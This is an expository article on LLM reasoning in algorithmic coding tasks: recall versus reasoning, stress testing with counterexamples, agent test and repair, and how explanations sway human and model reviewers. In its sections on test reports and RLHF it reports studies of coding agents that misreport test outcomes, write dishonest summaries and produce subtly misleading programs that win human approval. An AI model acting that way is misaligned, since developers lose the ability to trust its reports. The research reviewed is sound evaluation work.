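Some researchers take failures on altered tasks as evidence that models recall solutions instead of reasoning. Others reply that people make the same mistakes and that newer models make fewer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly the evidence has seemed to shift between these views. Apple researchers reported a complete collapse in accuracy under surprisingly simple conditions, and soon afterwards reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

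Some of the best evidence for recall comes from comparing older and newer problems in *AlgoBench*. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems published in 2020, but only 63.8% of those from 2024. Its scores on variants made from these problems hardly differed, at 44.2% for 2020 and 40.7% for 2024. If the newer problems were simply harder, their variants should be harder too, so GPT-4o had most likely seen more of the older originals, or their solutions, during training.

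A model's usual coding patterns also affect how often it follows explicit instructions. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models met more than 99% of the constraints that fitted those patterns. The rate was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against them, so the models still followed most of these instructions.

The comparison with people has some support, though little of it comes from programming. Students who try to repair Dijkstra's algorithm by adding a constant to every edge make a similar mistake. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people and models on a card-matching game in which the rule changes without notice. Psychologists call it a perseverative error when a player keeps applying the old rule. A statistical model of the choices suggested that the language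 models generally adapted to feedback faster than the people. But players in this game learn after each card whether they were right, while a programmer who overlooks a changed line gets no such feedback. A fair comparison would give the same altered tasks to programmers who know the originals well.

Progress between models is better documented. R1 recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable puzzles in Yan and colleagues' 2025 test, whereas several 2026 models rejected all 30 of the impossible mechanics problems. The tests are different, but the newer one also shows a rise within a single family, from 7 for Opus 4.8 to 23 for Opus 5 and 30 for Opus 5.5. (The trend isn't equally firm everywhere. Yang and Wang closely examined two gaps between older and newer versions of a model, and only one reappeared when they repeated the test.)

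Models can also avoid a familiar answer when a change to the problem is plainly visible. Dasu and colleagues included well-known problems with a twist, such as finding the run of numbers with the largest sum when the run must have an even length. In [3, −1, 2], the whole list has the largest sum, 4, but the best run of even length is 3, −1, with a sum of 2, so the textbook program gives the wrong answer. Across all 17 models, only 5% of responses to such problems recited the old solution or were otherwise unfounded. A model judge assigned these labels by comparing each response with a note about the twist, so some of the other 95% may still contain bugs. But if models could only recall solutions, far more responses should have given the textbook program.

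The two positions are largely compatible. Competent programmers also recall a known method first, then check that its conditions hold. Huang and colleagues object to applying a method *without* that check. GPT-5.4 solved more than half of the altered contest problems, which suggests that it often makes the check or finds the right method another way. But in about one attempt in twelve, it reused an algorithm that the new condition had ruled out, which shows that it sometimes does neither.

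Most of these experiments make the problem harder when they change the condition, so a failure could come from recitation or from the added difficulty. The two sliding-window variants, which allow a negative number only in the last place or only in the first, largely avoid this ambiguity. Both are easy, and neither is a standard exercise. A model that recites the plain window will get the first-place version wrong. A model that uses the queue whenever the word "negative" appears will get both right without having worked out where the sign matters, and only its argument could reveal this.

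## Finding a counterexample by running the code

A reader can refute a wrong correctness proof without following it, by finding an allowed input on which the program fails. Contest programmers routinely search for such inputs by stress testing, in which they compare the program's output with that of a slower program that is much easier to trust.

### Comparing a fast program with a slow one

For the sliding-window task, the slow program can simply try every run:

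```
best = infinity
for i = 1 to n:
    for j = i to n:
        if a[i] + ... + a[j] >= K:
            best = min(best, j - i + 1)
```

This follows the definition of the task and relies on nothing else about the numbers. It would be far too slow on a list of 100,000 numbers, but a list of six has only 21 runs.

The tester then writes a generator that produces short random lists within the constraints, and runs both programs on each list until their answers differ. Small numbers work best because their sums often land just above or below K, where mistakes tend to show. Finally, the tester shrinks the failing input by removing a number or bringing a value or K closer to zero, and keeps each change if the input is still allowed and the programs still disagree.

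Here is how that works on the awkward list that aakarshmadhavan ran into on Codeforces:

| List | K | Sliding window | Slow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84, −37, 32, 40, 95 | 167 | 5 | 3 |
| −37, 32, 40, 95 | 167 | no run | 3 |
| −37, 95 | 95 | no run | 1 |
| −1, 1 | 1 | no run | 1 |

The last list is the shortest possible counterexample, because a list with only one number can't expose the error. It also makes the false step in the proof easy to see. The window −1, 1 sums to 0, which is below K, but the shorter window containing only the 1 reaches K.

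Whether the search finds a counterexample depends on the generator. If it produces only positive numbers, the two programs will agree on every list, because the sliding window is correct for positive numbers. Even a million agreements would not be evidence that it is correct when negative numbers are allowed. To write a better generator, the tester has to notice the line in the limits that allows negative numbers, which the proof doesn't account for. (o4-mini-high's first tests on problem 2046B had a similar weakness, since they used only numbers from 1 to 3.) With the right range, the error is easy to find. When K = 1, the sliding window fails on one of the nine lists of two numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1.

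### Tests that share the mistake

Models that test their own code often skip the slow program and write down an input with the output they expect. Someone who believes the false step could choose [−1, 1] with K = 1 and expect "no run" because the whole list adds up to only 0. The sliding window also returns "no run", so the test passes and appears to confirm the false step, even though the input is a counterexample to it.

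*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes. The researchers collected wrong programs by five models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to detect, so the gap between the rates is more informative than either figure.

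*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. A faulty version wrongly reports that they differ. A model given this version wrote a test that required "false", whereas the test written from the correct version required "true".

A test needs the correct expected output as well as an input that triggers the fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received fault-triggering inputs and a description of the intended behaviour, but their corrected tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Running a slow program gives the expected output, so nobody has to predict it, but this helps only if the program is correct.

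### How often models find counterexamples

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark for this skill. Each of its 324 samples pairs a Codeforces problem with a plausible wrong program that someone submitted. The model has to write a program that prints a counterexample, which lets it construct inputs too long to type out. The model succeeds if the input satisfies the problem's constraints and the submitted program gives a wrong output on it.

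| | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved from scratch (estimate) | 10.8% | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| Counterexample from a single prompt | 2.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Counterexample when able to run code | 3.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Counterexample when shown a correct program | 3.7% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Random search | 4.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Random search against a correct program | 15.1% | 9.9% | not tested |

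The gap between the first two rows is surprising, because a model that can solve a problem has most of what it needs to refute a wrong solution. It can write its own program and compare the two. The first row is an estimate that Sinha and colleagues derived from the models' published contest ratings. Their formula gives a contestant an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals their rating, and about a 9% chance on one 400 points harder. The gap could still be large even if the estimate is quite inaccurate.

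In the last three rows, seeing a correct program hardly helped the models, but running the wrong program against a correct one raised V3's success rate from 4.0% to 15.1%. Some of the earlier searches must therefore have failed because the models had no reliable program to compare with. Even with this comparison, V3 missed about 85% of the errors. Random inputs evidently don't trigger most of these errors, so the tester has to work out what kind of input would.

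In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), test cases from human experts exposed 93.3% of the faults, while those from the best model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 43.8%.

The newest comparable figures come from *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Codeforces lets users "hack" a program that has passed the tests by submitting an input that breaks it, and Shi and colleagues built an agent that does the same. They tested it on programs that had passed one benchmark's tests but failed the official ones. The agent broke 64.83% of these programs with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.40% with GPT-5-mini and 35.65% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. With DeepSeek V3.2's thinking mode off, it broke 23.76%.

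These rates are much higher than REFUTE's, but the task is easier in some respects. The agent could run the target program, received feedback over several turns, and got credit if the program crashed or timed out, whereas REFUTE requires a wrong output. Feedback explains only a small part of the difference, since GPT-5-mini still broke 46.60% of the programs without it. The rest could come from better models, easier targets or looser scoring. Nobody seems to have tested this by running current models on REFUTE. As late as October 2026, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) still quoted the original results.

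### Tools and contest ratings

If running code helps a model catch its own errors, it should also raise the model's contest rating. Zheng and colleagues have indirect evidence that it does. With ten attempts per problem but no tools, o4-mini-medium reached a rating of 2334. OpenAI had published a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and multiple attempts. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. A contestant rated 2334 has about a 10% chance of solving a problem that a contestant rated 2719 has an even chance of solving.

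The conjecture is plausible but untested, because no one ran the same model on the same problems with and without a terminal. The amount of reasoning may also have differed. With one attempt, o4-mini-high was rated 2116, 323 points above the medium setting. Zheng and colleagues gave it at most three attempts because of the cost. If OpenAI's figure came from the high setting, tools would explain less of the gap.

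Comparing models without tools prevents them from testing their code, and may also understate what a model trained with tools could have learned to do unaided. Without tools, o4-mini-high made an unusually large number of compilation errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on a compiler during training and so had less need to write flawless code the first time.

A model with a terminal can compile its program and run the samples, compare it with a brute-force solver, or run small cases to look for a pattern. The last use can produce a correct program before anyone has an argument that it is correct. In the Codeforces problem Colouring Game, for example, the solution depends on a number calculated for each length of an alternating row of red and blue cells. These numbers repeat every 34 lengths, at least from length 100 onwards. A contestant can copy the pattern into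 twenty lines of code and pass. For games of this type, a theorem guarantees that a repeat will continue forever once it has lasted long enough, but a contestant who has only looked at the table hasn't proved that this one does.

### Revising a wrong program

Once a program has failed, the model still has to repair it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied how ten coding agents, models that edit and run code in a real project, handle repair. Each agent worked through chains of 20 requests on the same project, with a new conversation for each request. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but the agent didn't learn the result. In a separate setting, if the work failed, the agent received a single message saying that verification had failed and had one chance to make repairs.

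| Share of newly failing tests repaired | No message | After one message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 16.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.4% | 35.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9% | 28.0% |

The other five agents improved too. Agents without the message had moved on to the next request. Restarting them on the same code, still without the message, didn't help, so another look alone wasn't enough.

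More specific feedback worked better. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of failures after receiving the bare message once and between 54% and 59% after receiving it eight times, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as sending the bare message about three times. This is a good reason to send a model the counterexample itself when one is available.

In the full benchmark, the message raised the share of chains that ended with every test passing, by 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the agent. But it also raised the share in which the agent broke something that had worked before, by 3 to 9 points.

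When Cuadron and Gupta falsely told agents that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. Agents may still edit correct code unnecessarily, though. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to do nothing. All four models edited the correct code in most of their 50 runs. Many of these edits may be harmless, but they suggest that the models followed the request without confirming that there was a bug.

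An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for outside feedback. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages and compared the results of their final tests with those of hidden tests. The work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% of the time when they failed, so an agent learned very little about the hidden requirements from its own results.

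Agents' tests were especially misleading after an earlier mistake. When the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, 28.7% of the agents' passing tests accompanied work that failed the hidden tests, compared with 75.5% when the previous stage had failed. Much of this increase probably arises because work built on broken code often fails, so the tests themselves may not have become worse. Either way, the agent usually gets a reassuring result when it is wrong. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error.

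### Reports of tests that did not pass

DeepSeek R1 wrote that its program for problem 2046B passed all the samples, although the program fails the second one and R1 apparently never ran it. Coding agents can run tests, but a person who relies on an agent's final report still has to trust its account of the tests.

Newer models are much better at admitting a failure that is plain from the record. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised Anthropic's June 2026 system card, describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also found few cases of outright pretence. Fourteen combinations of model and software each did 12 small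 jobs that offered a shortcut. Most combinations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice.

Reports from ordinary work look worse. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations with developers against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). These claims range from file counts to explanations of a bug, so the share of reports with a false claim about tests must be lower.

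A second sample consists of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In one of these, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to a single line, which gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent announced "All clean", but that line can appear even when there are errors, and a later run found one.

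A more common mistake, found in 56 claims (16.5%), was to treat a real edit or test as proof of something it hadn't shown. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it was meant for. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plug-in should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

Another case closely resembles a proof that omits a condition. An agent had to make sure a database had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before checking the indexes. The tests were genuine and the agent reported their results correctly, but neither test covered that kind of table.

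This may explain why the two sets of figures differ so much. A model that reports every failed test can still overstate what the passing tests show. Yang and colleagues' examples also come from users' everyday sessions, where nobody had planted an obvious failure. Their detector, which compares each claim with the agent's log, found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while simply asking the same underlying model to look for them found 59.71%.

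### What passing tests leave open

One counterexample refutes a proof that a program is correct, but passing any practical number of tests can't replace the proof. A computer can try all of the roughly 1.8 million lists of six whole numbers between −5 and 5. But the original sliding-window task allows up to 100,000 numbers, each between 1 and 10,000, so there are 10^400,000 lists of the maximum length alone for each value of K.

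Small inputs catch many logical errors, but some errors appear only on large inputs. In the version with negative numbers, values can be as high as 100,000, so a list of the maximum length can add up to ten billion. A program that stores the sum in a signed 32-bit integer, which holds values only up to about 2.1 billion, could pass every test on six small numbers and then fail on that list.

Public test sets also miss errors. On 1,000 contest problems, Shi and colleagues found that the tests in CodeContests rejected only 76.33% of the wrong programs. A newer version of the collection rejected 85.72%, and adding the inputs found by their agent raised the rate to 96.31%. On their stricter benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about one in fifty of its previously accepted programs were wrong.

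Tests on inputs that meet the constraints also can't reveal a flawed proof of a correct program. To check the proof, a tester can run the program on an input that breaks a constraint. If the program fails, as the sliding window does on [−1, 1], any valid proof must use that constraint.

*Learning to Disprove* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics on a large scale. It takes true theorems written in the proof-checking language Lean, removes conditions from them to make roughly 575,000 variants, and trains models to find counterexamples. The trained models did substantially better at this than existing ones. When a search finds nothing, the condition may be unnecessary, or the counterexample may be too large or too unusual for the search to reach. Only a proof of the theorem without the condition can rule out the second possibility.

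## How people and model judges respond to convincing explanations

Many readers accept a program because its explanation is convincing, without searching for a counterexample. This is less reliable the more often wrong programs come with equally convincing explanations.

### What a convincing proof is worth as evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's code is right 70% of the time. A convincing correctness proof accompanies 95% of the right programs and 85% of the wrong ones. There is also a set of tests that 98% of the right programs pass, along with 10% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 programs, this gives:

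| What the reader knows | Right programs | Wrong programs | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the model wrote the code | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| The proof is convincing | 665 | 255 | 72% |
| The proof is not convincing | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| The tests pass | 686 | 30 | 96% |
| The tests fail | 14 | 270 | 5% |

A convincing proof raises the probability that a program is right by only about two percentage points, because right programs are just 1.1 times as likely as wrong ones to have one. By comparison, right programs are 9.8 times as likely to pass the tests. An unconvincing proof is more informative than a convincing one, since it is three times as common among wrong programs (15% against 5%). If a program has already passed the tests, a convincing proof adds less than half a percentage point, assuming that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

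The 85% figure matters most here, and it is hard to measure. *Between the Commits* (2026) checked what Claude told the developer of one software project. Claude's statements were 91.1% accurate when it explained an existing mechanism and 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix, and roughly one response in four or five contained an inaccuracy. These figures measure how often explanations were wrong, but not how often the wrong ones were convincing. That also depends on the reader, since someone who spots more errors will find fewer wrong proofs convincing.

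### Training a model on human approval

Some training methods could make wrong answers more convincing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to get higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Raters approve all 40 right answers and 30% of the 60 wrong ones, for a total of 58. The model could gain about 12 more approvals either by answering 17 more questions correctly or by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve half of them. Training rewards both changes equally, and persuasiveness may be easier to learn.

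In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models that are now far out of date. For the programming part, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a rating model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had typically written two or three simple tests before judging a program. The substitute reward agreed with human judgements (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

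Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs written before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the training and 47.9% of the wrong programs written after it. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the difference.

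The wrong programs had also become harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches and loops, so the students relied more on tests, but their tests were simple and the programs often passed them. In one problem, a cinema clerk starts with no money and must give change to a queue of customers paying with notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The untrained model's program looked at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the students easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program included this check but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests that a student wrote for it.

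The students saw no explanations, so this result is about misleading code. Wen and colleagues tested written arguments in a separate task, in which people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. People accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers in one version of the experiment, up from 41.0% before training, and 70.2% in another, up from 46.7%. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, with subtler fallacies and more believable invented evidence.

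Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this part of the study. The rating model never saw the text that the question was about. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the text, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that wasn't enough to answer the question, so it could learn little except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

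Their evidence is also limited, because they reran only one version of the experiment and didn't repeat the human evaluations. When they cut the text again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the ratings rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

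The objections to the programming result are weaker. Training cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward came from real tests, so the model could earn it by writing correct programs. A comparison by Wen and colleagues also supports their explanation. When they rewarded the model only for programs that passed all the tests, more programs were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

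Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training. The 2024 study is therefore suggestive at best about written correctness proofs. Its arguments were about reading comprehension, and they come from the part of the study with the more serious flaws.

### Programmers and incomplete comments

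More recent experiments have tested how well programmers judge AI output with and without explanations. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge *assertions*, lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a stated condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions for 26 short functions. Participants assumed each function was correct and decided whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately.

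They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If 70% of assertions are correct, an assertion has a 77% chance of being correct when such a reader accepts it and a 55% chance when the reader rejects it.

The most deceptive assertion was for a function that returns the numbers found in both of two lists, sorted and without repeats. The assertion requires the output to be every number in the first list that also appears in the second, sorted but with repeats kept. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. It fails whenever a shared number appears more than once in the first list, which the task allows. Neither example printed with the function exposes the problem. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who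 saw the correct one accepted it.

For a parenthesis-matching function, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. More experienced programmers were no more accurate than the others.

Kaufman and colleagues also varied the comment that came with each assertion. Comments described the assertion exactly, left out a constraint, added one, or did both, and some assertions had no comment. Overall, comments didn't significantly improve accuracy, and those that left out a constraint led to significantly lower accuracy than exact ones. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with these incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, although that difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

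This is the closest available evidence on rationales that skip a condition. The match is imperfect because the comments described what an assertion checks and didn't argue that it was right. An exact comment on a wrong assertion only restates the wrong condition in English, so the reader still has to compare it with the task, which may be why exact comments didn't help.

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. Misleading proofs had similarly slowed the graders in Zurich.

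### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Explanations can affect trust without making readers more accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón et al., 2026), 34 people decided whether to accept nine real changes to Python programs, with advice from GPT-4o. For some changes, they saw only GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject. For others, they also saw its reasons, or its reasons plus detailed notes on particular lines.

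Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with the recommendation alone, 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with detailed notes. Only the difference between the lowest and highest scores was statistically significant. People agreed with GPT-4o most often, in 89.22% of decisions, when they saw its reasons without the notes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may prompt people to question the advice. The agreement rates don't measure how good the decisions were, because they count agreement with wrong advice the same as agreement with right advice. A mistake in assigning the tasks also gave the three conditions an uneven mix of changes.

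In an experiment with 173 programmers, Li, Treude and Turel (*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, 2025) provided AI solutions with or without AI-written comments, then measured how similar the programmers' submissions were to those solutions. The comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of expertise.

*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested explanations of Python's error messages. Participants found the AI-written versions easier to read and less mentally demanding than the original messages, but the researchers warn that explanations that feel clearer may not help people fix their code.

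### Models as judges of code

Developers also use models to review code, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. A persuasive explanation might mislead a model judge too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Moon and colleagues in which model judges responded to surface features of code that should not have affected their verdicts. That study doesn't show how large the effect of a confident explanation would be.

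Model judges often make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

An overly strict judge can still be useful if the user knows about its bias. Suppose 70% of programs are right, and a judge rejects 59% of the right ones and accepts 3.5% of the wrong ones. A program it accepts then has a 96% chance of being right, about the same as one that passed the invented tests. But a program it rejects still has a 59% chance of being right, so the rejection is only a weak reason to discard it. These figures might change if every wrong program came with a persuasive proof.

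*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) looked at why model judges reject correct code. In 19% of these cases, the model misinterpreted a statement in the program. In others, it rejected the code for using parts of the standard Java library whose code wasn't shown.

Asking a model judge to explain its verdict does not reliably improve the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached it. The user then has to check the judge's explanation as well as the original proof.

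Judging an algorithm described in prose is a slightly different task. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert on 18 of the 22 editorials (82%), only three more than a judge that approved every editorial would have (15, or 68%). Gemini also had an expert-written editorial to compare each one with, which a programmer asking a model to check a new solution normally doesn't have.

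### Checking proofs in a restricted language

Proof checking is hard to measure when proofs are written in prose, because experts can disagree about whether a brief step is a gap. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) avoid this problem in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* by using a small formal language called NDL. NDL covers *propositional logic*, which deals with statements built with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its proofs use *natural deduction*, in which each step applies a fixed rule to statements already assumed or derived.

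For example, a proof may go from "if the list is sorted, the search works" and "the list is sorted" to "the search works". It may not go from the first statement and "the search works" to "the list is sorted", because the search might work on an unsorted list by luck. The rules of NDL fit in a short prompt, and a program can check whether each step follows them.

Two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, judged proofs that they had written themselves and proofs by the other model. The table shows how often their verdicts were right:

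| Judge | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 89% |
| o3 | 92% | 81% |

o3 was 11 percentage points less accurate on its own proofs than on Gemini's. Its proofs could simply have been harder to judge, but Gemini's accuracy on the two sets differed by only two points. o3 therefore seems to have had particular trouble judging its own work, while Gemini showed no such weakness. For someone using o3, a second model would have been the better checker. That might not be true of newer models.

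Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often make a logical error in a proof but reject the same step when they see it alone. This suggests checking a prose proof by asking about one step at a time, without the surrounding argument. For the sliding window, the question could be: "The numbers in a window add up to less than K. Must every shorter window with the same right end also add up to less than K?" The answer depends on whether negative numbers are allowed, which is easier to notice without the smooth prose around the step.

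This may work less well for prose than for NDL. In NDL, a proof must state everything it uses, whereas a proof in English can rely on a condition without mentioning it. Someone has to find the missing step before they can ask a model about it.

### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations have helped in some experiments, mainly when they made it easier to compare the program with the task. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals an AI's account of how it had analysed data, but not its code. The researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who were best at finding them. Participants still missed many serious flaws, and they noticed faulty logic more often than omissions.

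One task asked how much sales would increase if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in ordinary paragraphs, compared with eight of nine when it was divided into labelled steps. When Virk and Liu added alternative methods to each step, only four of nine noticed. The groups were small, and the steps made a clear difference only for this flaw, which was fairly obvious. Still, the result suggests that a clear layout helps people notice an omission, and that extra material can undo this benefit.

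In a follow-up study by Kaufman and colleagues, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often compared an assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. One of them noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". All ten used this method at least once on most of the assertions that the original participants had found easy. They also tried specific inputs on which an assertion might fail, though mostly to confirm a doubt they already had. They went by intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

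*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to translate most of a Python program into plain English, so the explanation can't easily leave out a step or describe a different program. A model then compares the explanation with the user's request, highlights suspicious lines and generates questions about them for the user, such as whether the program should discard certain records.

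Yuan and colleagues first examined about 200 bugs from each of two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% and 83% of the bugs, respectively, could be recognised from the English description, most of them from one line and its neighbours. On two benchmarks, the full system raised pass@1 from a range of 28.7–73.2% to a range of 65.4–93.5%. The description doesn't account for all of this gain, since the system also asks questions, repairs the code and runs automatic checks. The approach is better at showing *what* a program does than why its algorithm is correct.

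A correctness proof can be made easier to check in a similar way, by naming the condition and showing the step that uses it. Here are two rationales for the sliding window:

- "We shrink the window as far as possible, so we always find the shortest one."
- "No number is negative, so removing numbers from the left can't raise the sum. Once the sum falls below K, every shorter window ending here is also below K."

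With the second rationale, the reader can check whether the task rules out negative numbers, and then whether the step follows. If the task allows values down to −100,000, the proof fails at the first check. The first rationale reads equally well whether or not the task allows negative numbers, so the reader has to find the missing condition without help.

In the invented example from the probability calculation, 85% of wrong programs came with a convincing proof, and seeing a convincing proof raised the probability that the program is right from 70% to 72%. If such checks exposed half of the convincing proofs of wrong programs and never led the reader to reject a valid proof, a proof that survived would raise the probability to 84%. If they exposed three quarters, it would be 91%. None of these experiments measured how many wrong correctness proofs readers would catch this way, and a proof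 can still name the right condition and misuse it.

In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT to help them write proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Seven of the students trusted ChatGPT, and two of those seven said this was partly because they could verify its suggestions with Dafny.

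## Machine-checked proofs and the risk of a wrong specification

Tools such as Dafny and Lean check proofs by fixed rules, so a proof with a missing step fails however well it reads. The students who checked ChatGPT's suggestions with Dafny therefore didn't have to decide whether an argument was convincing. But someone first has to state the task in the tool's language, and if that statement is wrong, the tool can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

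### What the checker accepts and rejects

A specification consists of *preconditions*, which state what the program may assume about its input, and *postconditions*, which state what must be true of its output. Verifiers usually mark them with the words "requires" and "ensures". In simplified form, a specification for the sliding-window task could read:

```
requires  K >= 1
requires  every number in the list is at least 0
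ensures   no run shorter than best has a sum of at least K
ensures   if best is finite, some run of length best has a sum of at least K
```

If no run qualifies, `best` stays infinite, and the third line means that no run of any length reaches K. The specification doesn't cover windows or speed, so the slow program that tries every run also satisfies it. A verified program can therefore still exceed a contest's time limit.

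A verifier can't run a loop on every possible list, so it needs invariants. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The program uses binary search to find the first position of a target in a sorted list. Its invariants state that everything before the current search range is smaller than the target and everything after it is at least as large. Verus checks them at the start of the loop, in each round and at the end, as in a written proof. The program also names the length of the search range as a quantity that shrinks each round, which shows that the loop stops.

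For the sliding window, the verifier can use the same invariant as the written proof. Like that proof, it must also show that removing `a[left]` doesn't raise the sum, which the second precondition guarantees.

Without that precondition, the step is unjustified, and a phrase like "as far as possible" can't justify it. The claim is also false, as the list [−1, 1] with K = 1 shows, so no valid proof exists and a sound checker must reject every attempt.

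The checker also makes it harder to overlook K ≥ 1, because it requires a proof that the program never reads past the end of the list.

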